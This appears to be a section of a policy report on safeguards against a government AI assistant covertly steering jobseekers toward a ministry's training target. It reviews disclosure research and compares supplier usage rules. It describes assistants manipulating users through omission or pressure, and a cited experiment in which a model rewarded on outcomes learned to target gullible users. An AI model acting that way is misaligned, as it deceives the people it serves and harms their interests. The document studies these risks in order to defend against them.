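Bovens suspected that nudges work better when people don't know they are being nudged. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning*, using a form on which people state what treatment they would want if they were near death and too ill to speak. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were Carnegie Mellon graduates and New York Times readers. For five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, the researchers had ticked an answer in advance. The ticked answers favoured prolonging life on some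 forms and comfort on others, and participants could change any of them.

Without a warning, people chose comfort 46.9% of the time on forms that defaulted to comfort and 30.2% on the other forms, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Among people who were told about the defaults before they started, the difference was about 10 points, so the warning may have removed around two fifths of the effect.

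The researchers then told the unwarned group about the defaults and had them fill in the form again with nothing pre-ticked. Their new answers still differed by 11 points, depending on which form they had seen first. Telling a jobseeker about the enrolment target after she has made up her mind may therefore do little to undo the steering.

Later studies mostly find that disclosing a nudge weakens it only a little. Bruns and others ran three laboratory experiments on environmental choices in 2018, and Coglode's *Transparency Effect* summarises their conclusion as being that honesty need not make a nudge less effective. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants and found that announced nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. But that advantage disappeared when the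 analysis used only studies that included a group without a nudge. Two corrections for publication bias also reduced it to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40.

These results may not carry over to a conversation. Of the 117 effects in the analysis, 103 concern defaults, and only two come from field experiments. Nine of the effects on behaviour concern nudges that work through information, which is closer to what an assistant does. In those nine, announced nudges did slightly worse than hidden ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, also finds that disclosure generally doesn't make nudges less effective, but warns that weaknesses in the studies limit this conclusion.

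Some kinds of disclosure may even make a nudge more effective. The University of Pennsylvania describes a review of 87 tests in which disclosure strengthened the nudge in 38% and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge works was the only kind of disclosure that seemed to strengthen it.

### Labels on AI-written messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

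The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label. Allowing for chance, it could have removed at most about 1.7 points, or less than a fifth of the effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why it made so little difference.

The researchers chose policies that few people hold firm views on, and had the model argue from evidence and expert opinion. A label might matter more on a message that tried to sound like a friend. Other findings are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment where arguments labelled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another experiment, the label made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality,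 which is worrying if an assistant knows a jobseeker's history.

A jobseeker using the employment service's assistant knows that she is talking to AI, but not that the ministry wants more trainees. None of these label experiments disclosed an operator's target. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot loses influence when people think it is politically biased, which suggests that disclosing a motive could matter more than disclosing who wrote the words, at least in politics.

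### What a notice can and can't do

Suppose covert steering would bring the ministry its 2,000 extra trainees a month. If a notice about the target weakened the steering as much as the warning weakened the defaults on the medical forms, about 1,100 would still enrol. If the notice worked like the average disclosure in the later studies, nearly all 2,000 would. The ministry therefore has a poor excuse for secrecy, since disclosing the target might lose it few trainees.

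For the same reason, a notice alone doesn't protect jobseekers. Most of the people a covert assistant would have pushed onto the wrong course might still take it. But the notice lets a jobseeker discount the advice, complain about the policy or look for another opinion, none of which she could do about a target she didn't know existed.

"The ministry wants more people to take this course" discloses the motive, but it could sound like an order because the advice comes from the office that pays her. It would be better to add, "You can say no, and your payments will stay the same," so that she knows how refusing would affect her.

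A stronger safeguard is to always tell people about the options the department would rather they didn't take, as that second sentence does. The employment service could have ordinary software attach the sentence to every answer about the course, so that the model can't leave it out. Maier and colleagues' airline experiment offers some support for this approach, since the sponsored recommendations almost disappeared when the customer asked for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable flight.

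The added sentence makes answers slightly longer and may reduce the number of trainees. People may also stop reading it after seeing it ten times. It covers only the option somebody thought to include, so a jobseeker could learn that she may decline the ministry's course and still not hear about a better one at the local college.

### Publish the instructions and record every change

Publishing the official target and the system prompt would prevent the simplest kind of covert steering, a hidden line in the prompt that promotes the course. Publishing prompts is feasible, since Anthropic does so for its own Claude products, according to Lawfare, although other AI companies keep theirs private. Lawfare also notes that prompts can change rapidly, so the ministry should publish a log with the date of each change, the reason for it and the official who approved it.

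The Government Digital Service keeps GOV.UK Chat's prompts private because publishing them would help attackers. An employment service could publish its instructions about benefits, courses and targets, and keep only its security rules private. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the private part contained no policy instructions.

The ministry could also publish a hash of the whole prompt after every change. If a judge later asked for April's prompt, an expert could compute the hash of the text the ministry handed over and check that it matched the published one. This takes almost no work and keeps the wording private. It doesn't prove that the assistant was using that prompt, because checking that requires access to the servers.

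Officials who know the public will read the prompt may put the target elsewhere, so the log should also cover the documents, search settings and ideal answers.

### Measure compliance, but don't reward it

The ministry should not reward the model in training for enrolments, tax payments or closed claims, because a model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to pick out gullible users. It should also bar managers from keeping whichever prompt leads to the most enrolments.

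The ministry needs outcome data to find out whether the assistant is steering people, so a complete ban on those data would go too far. The ministry could instead let auditors see enrolment figures for each version, while the team that writes the prompts sees only accuracy, completeness and later regret. The assistant would probably improve enrolment more slowly under this rule. The rule would also be easy to evade if a colleague passed the minister's monthly figure to the team.

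### Keep advice away from enforcement

Work coaches and fraud staff should have no routine access to transcripts. The ministry can enforce this with separate storage, a short list of people who may open a conversation, and access logs that an outsider checks. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (2025), a survey experiment in Estonia, offers a little evidence that privacy concerns are related to whether people intend to use a government chatbot to obtain a service. It found no such relationship for using one to get information. How well the chatbot explained itself and how much information it gave were unrelated to intended use.

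Those are stated intentions about imagined services, so they can't show how many people stay silent out of fear. But they suggest that separation will matter more once an assistant handles applications. The ministry will lose some evidence of fraud as a result of separation. Separation is most likely to fail through exceptions, as when one for serious fraud is gradually extended to missed appointments.

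### People to talk to, and money when advice is wrong

Some jobseekers need to talk to a person, and the assistant should give them a phone number before they have to look for one. If 2% of the 100,000 monthly users called and each call took 15 minutes, the service would need 500 hours of staff time a month, or about four full-time advisers. A phone line is therefore one of the more expensive safeguards, and it conflicts with any target for fewer calls. It also does little good if the advisers have the same enrolment target as the assistant.

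**Redress.** An agency has little financial reason to correct its assistant's mistakes if the people who relied on them bear the losses. The employment service could promise not to penalise anyone who reasonably followed a recorded answer, and to repay any money they lost. If wrong answers led to 100 British-style 28-day sanctions a month, at £389.20 each, compensation would cost about £39,000 a month.

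Users need their own copies of the conversation to claim this money. If each copy had a digital signature that revealed any later editing, a jobseeker could prove what the assistant told her without giving her work coach access to everything she has typed. The promise should cover missing facts about her rights as well as false statements, because otherwise she could not claim when the assistant steered her only by leaving facts out.

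Independent audit is the best safeguard against steering that nobody reports. The auditor would repeat the matched questions each week and run a trial with a neutral version once a year. The weekly questions are cheap, but the auditor's staff would cost more. If 3,300 people used the neutral version for a month and the live version really raised enrolment by two percentage points, the ministry would lose only about 66 trainees. Audits can fail if the ministry chooses the auditor, sets the questions or gets a warning before each test.

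An auditor looks for patterns and can't advise each jobseeker, so people also need advisers who answer only to them, such as staff at a law centre or welfare charity. Claimants with that kind of help won most of the completed challenges in the Public Law Project's study. Such advisers are expensive per person and can reach only a small share of 100,000 users. Their independence is weak if the ministry they criticise funds them.

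### What model suppliers let a government do

A ministry that builds on a supplier's model has to accept the supplier's terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's (here, that would be the ministry), then the user's. In one example, OpenAI wants the model to obey a shop that tells its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers to the shop's own products.

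Honesty and objectivity are defaults in this system. The model should not normally mislead people, even by withholding something important, but a developer can override this rule with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users toward "an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis or omission. That does little to protect the jobseeker, because the model would be following the ministry's agenda.

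Developers' instructions are private by default. OpenAI doesn't want the model to follow them without telling the user when that would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions the developer has marked confidential. A ministry could therefore remove this protection by adding one sentence that marks its instructions confidential.

OpenAI sets some limits that no developer can override. It promises not to let its models be used to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine their autonomy or erode civic participation. Its models must also refuse to create content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, though they may write political arguments for a broad audience.

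OpenAI gives developers so much freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too heavily to lose out to competitors, though an employment service has none. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a promise never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity, but that promise covers only the company's own products, such as ChatGPT.

Anthropic's rules are stricter in some ways. Its *Usage Policy* bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. The wording resembles the EU's ban but applies even without significant harm. Anthropic also forbids misleading information about laws and procedures, which should cover an assistant that hides the right to refuse a course.

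Before an individual receives advice about their legal rights or obligations, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review it. General explanations of the law are exempt. The assistant could therefore explain that the course is voluntary, but might need a human to check its advice on how the rules apply to one jobseeker's unusual case. Decisions about benefits also need human review, unless they are wholly favourable to the claimant and the law permits skipping the review.

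The table applies the two companies' published rules to the invented ministry. Neither company has ruled on these cases.

| The ministry's instruction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the course where relevant | Allowed | Allowed if the answers don't mislead |
| Don't volunteer that the course is voluntary | Can override the honesty default, but may breach the ban on manipulation | Probably banned as misleading |
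| Press hardest on people afraid of losing payments | Probably banned as manipulation | Banned if the pressure is deceptive or abusive |
| Defend a benefit cut whenever someone asks about it | Allowed if general, but not if tailored to manipulate a particular group | Allowed if accurate and open about its source |
| Rate jobseekers' trustworthiness from their chats | May breach the bans on surveillance and manipulation | Banned without notice or consent |

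Anthropic may agree to restrictions with certain government customers that differ from those in its public policy if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and other safeguards adequately limit the harm. A citizen therefore can't tell from the policy which rules apply to a particular ministry, so an assessor should ask for the contract.

Suppliers can also loosen their rules. An earlier Anthropic policy banned promoting any particular political "candidate, party, issue or position". The current policy focuses on deception, intimidation and disruption. An assistant that openly and accurately argued for the government's policies might have broken the earlier policy but not the current one.

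The companies mostly check compliance themselves. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models, accepts reports of harmful answers and can suspend a customer, but citizens can report only what they notice. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow its rules and admits that the models don't yet follow them fully, but those tests don't include the ministry's instructions. A supplier may also be reluctant to punish a large government customer, so its rules are a useful second safeguard but can't replace an outside audit.

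### Gaming, lost take-up and delay

People could use published instructions to trick the assistant, but a jobseeker who reads the instruction about training only finds out what the ministry wants. Officials who know which questions an auditor will ask can improve only those answers, so the auditor's questions should stay secret until after each test. The ministry's own test answers can be public.

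The effect on take-up is a more serious problem. If the course suits three quarters of the 2,000 extra trainees, then each month a neutral assistant would save 500 people from wasting their time but leave 1,500 without a course that would have helped them. Someone who cares only about total benefit could reasonably prefer steering.

The ministry can promote the course openly, and the disclosure experiments suggest that it would keep much of the effect. An assistant can likewise tell every pensioner on a low income about Pension Credit and explain that the government wants more people to claim it. If open promotion still misses some people who would benefit, the ministry can offer practical help with registration.

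Audits can also delay urgent corrections. If the assistant gives the wrong payment date, staff should fix it within the hour and have the auditor review the change afterwards. Only changes that affect how the assistant describes a target need approval in advance. The ministry could publish how often officials skip advance approval, to stop them from calling everything urgent. Every change of model should also trigger new tests, because a different model can answer the same prompt differently.

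### A set of safeguards for the jobseekers' assistant

The employment service should adopt all of the safeguards below if it can afford them. The cost estimates are rough and depend on the assumptions above.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed notice of the target and the right to decline | Almost nothing | Jobseekers who think the course is compulsory |
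| Published targets, policy instructions and change log | A little staff time | A new line promoting the course |
| No training or choice of versions by enrolment | Slower growth in enrolment | Wording that works by frightening people |
| Transcripts kept from enforcement staff | Some missed fraud | Questions that jobseekers are afraid to ask |
| A phone line with trained staff | About four advisers | Unusual cases that the assistant gets wrong |
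| Compensation for wrong or incomplete advice | About £39,000 a month | Losses that jobseekers bear quietly |
| Outside audit, with weekly questions and a yearly trial | Auditors' pay and about 66 enrolments a year | Slanted documents and pressure on a minority |
| Independent welfare advisers | High for each person helped | Bad advice that a jobseeker has no reason to doubt |

If its budget were cut, the ministry would probably drop the outside audit first. Closing the phone line would bring complaints within days, and the notice costs too little to be worth cutting. Few jobseekers would realize that the audit had stopped, and ministers would avoid some awkward findings.

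Suppose someone then changed the search settings so that the ministry's brochure ranked above a page about college courses. The fixed notice would still be accurate and the prompt would be unchanged. If the change log covered search settings, it might describe the change as "improved relevance". If 1% of the 30,000 people who ask about training would have been better off at a college, 300 jobseekers a month could take the wrong course, and most would have no reason to complain.

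Asking the audit questions monthly would be better than asking them weekly. A slant could then go unnoticed for a few weeks longer, but the auditor would still have a good chance of finding it. It is safest for parliament to pay the auditor directly, so that the ministry can't save money by ending the checks on its own assistant.
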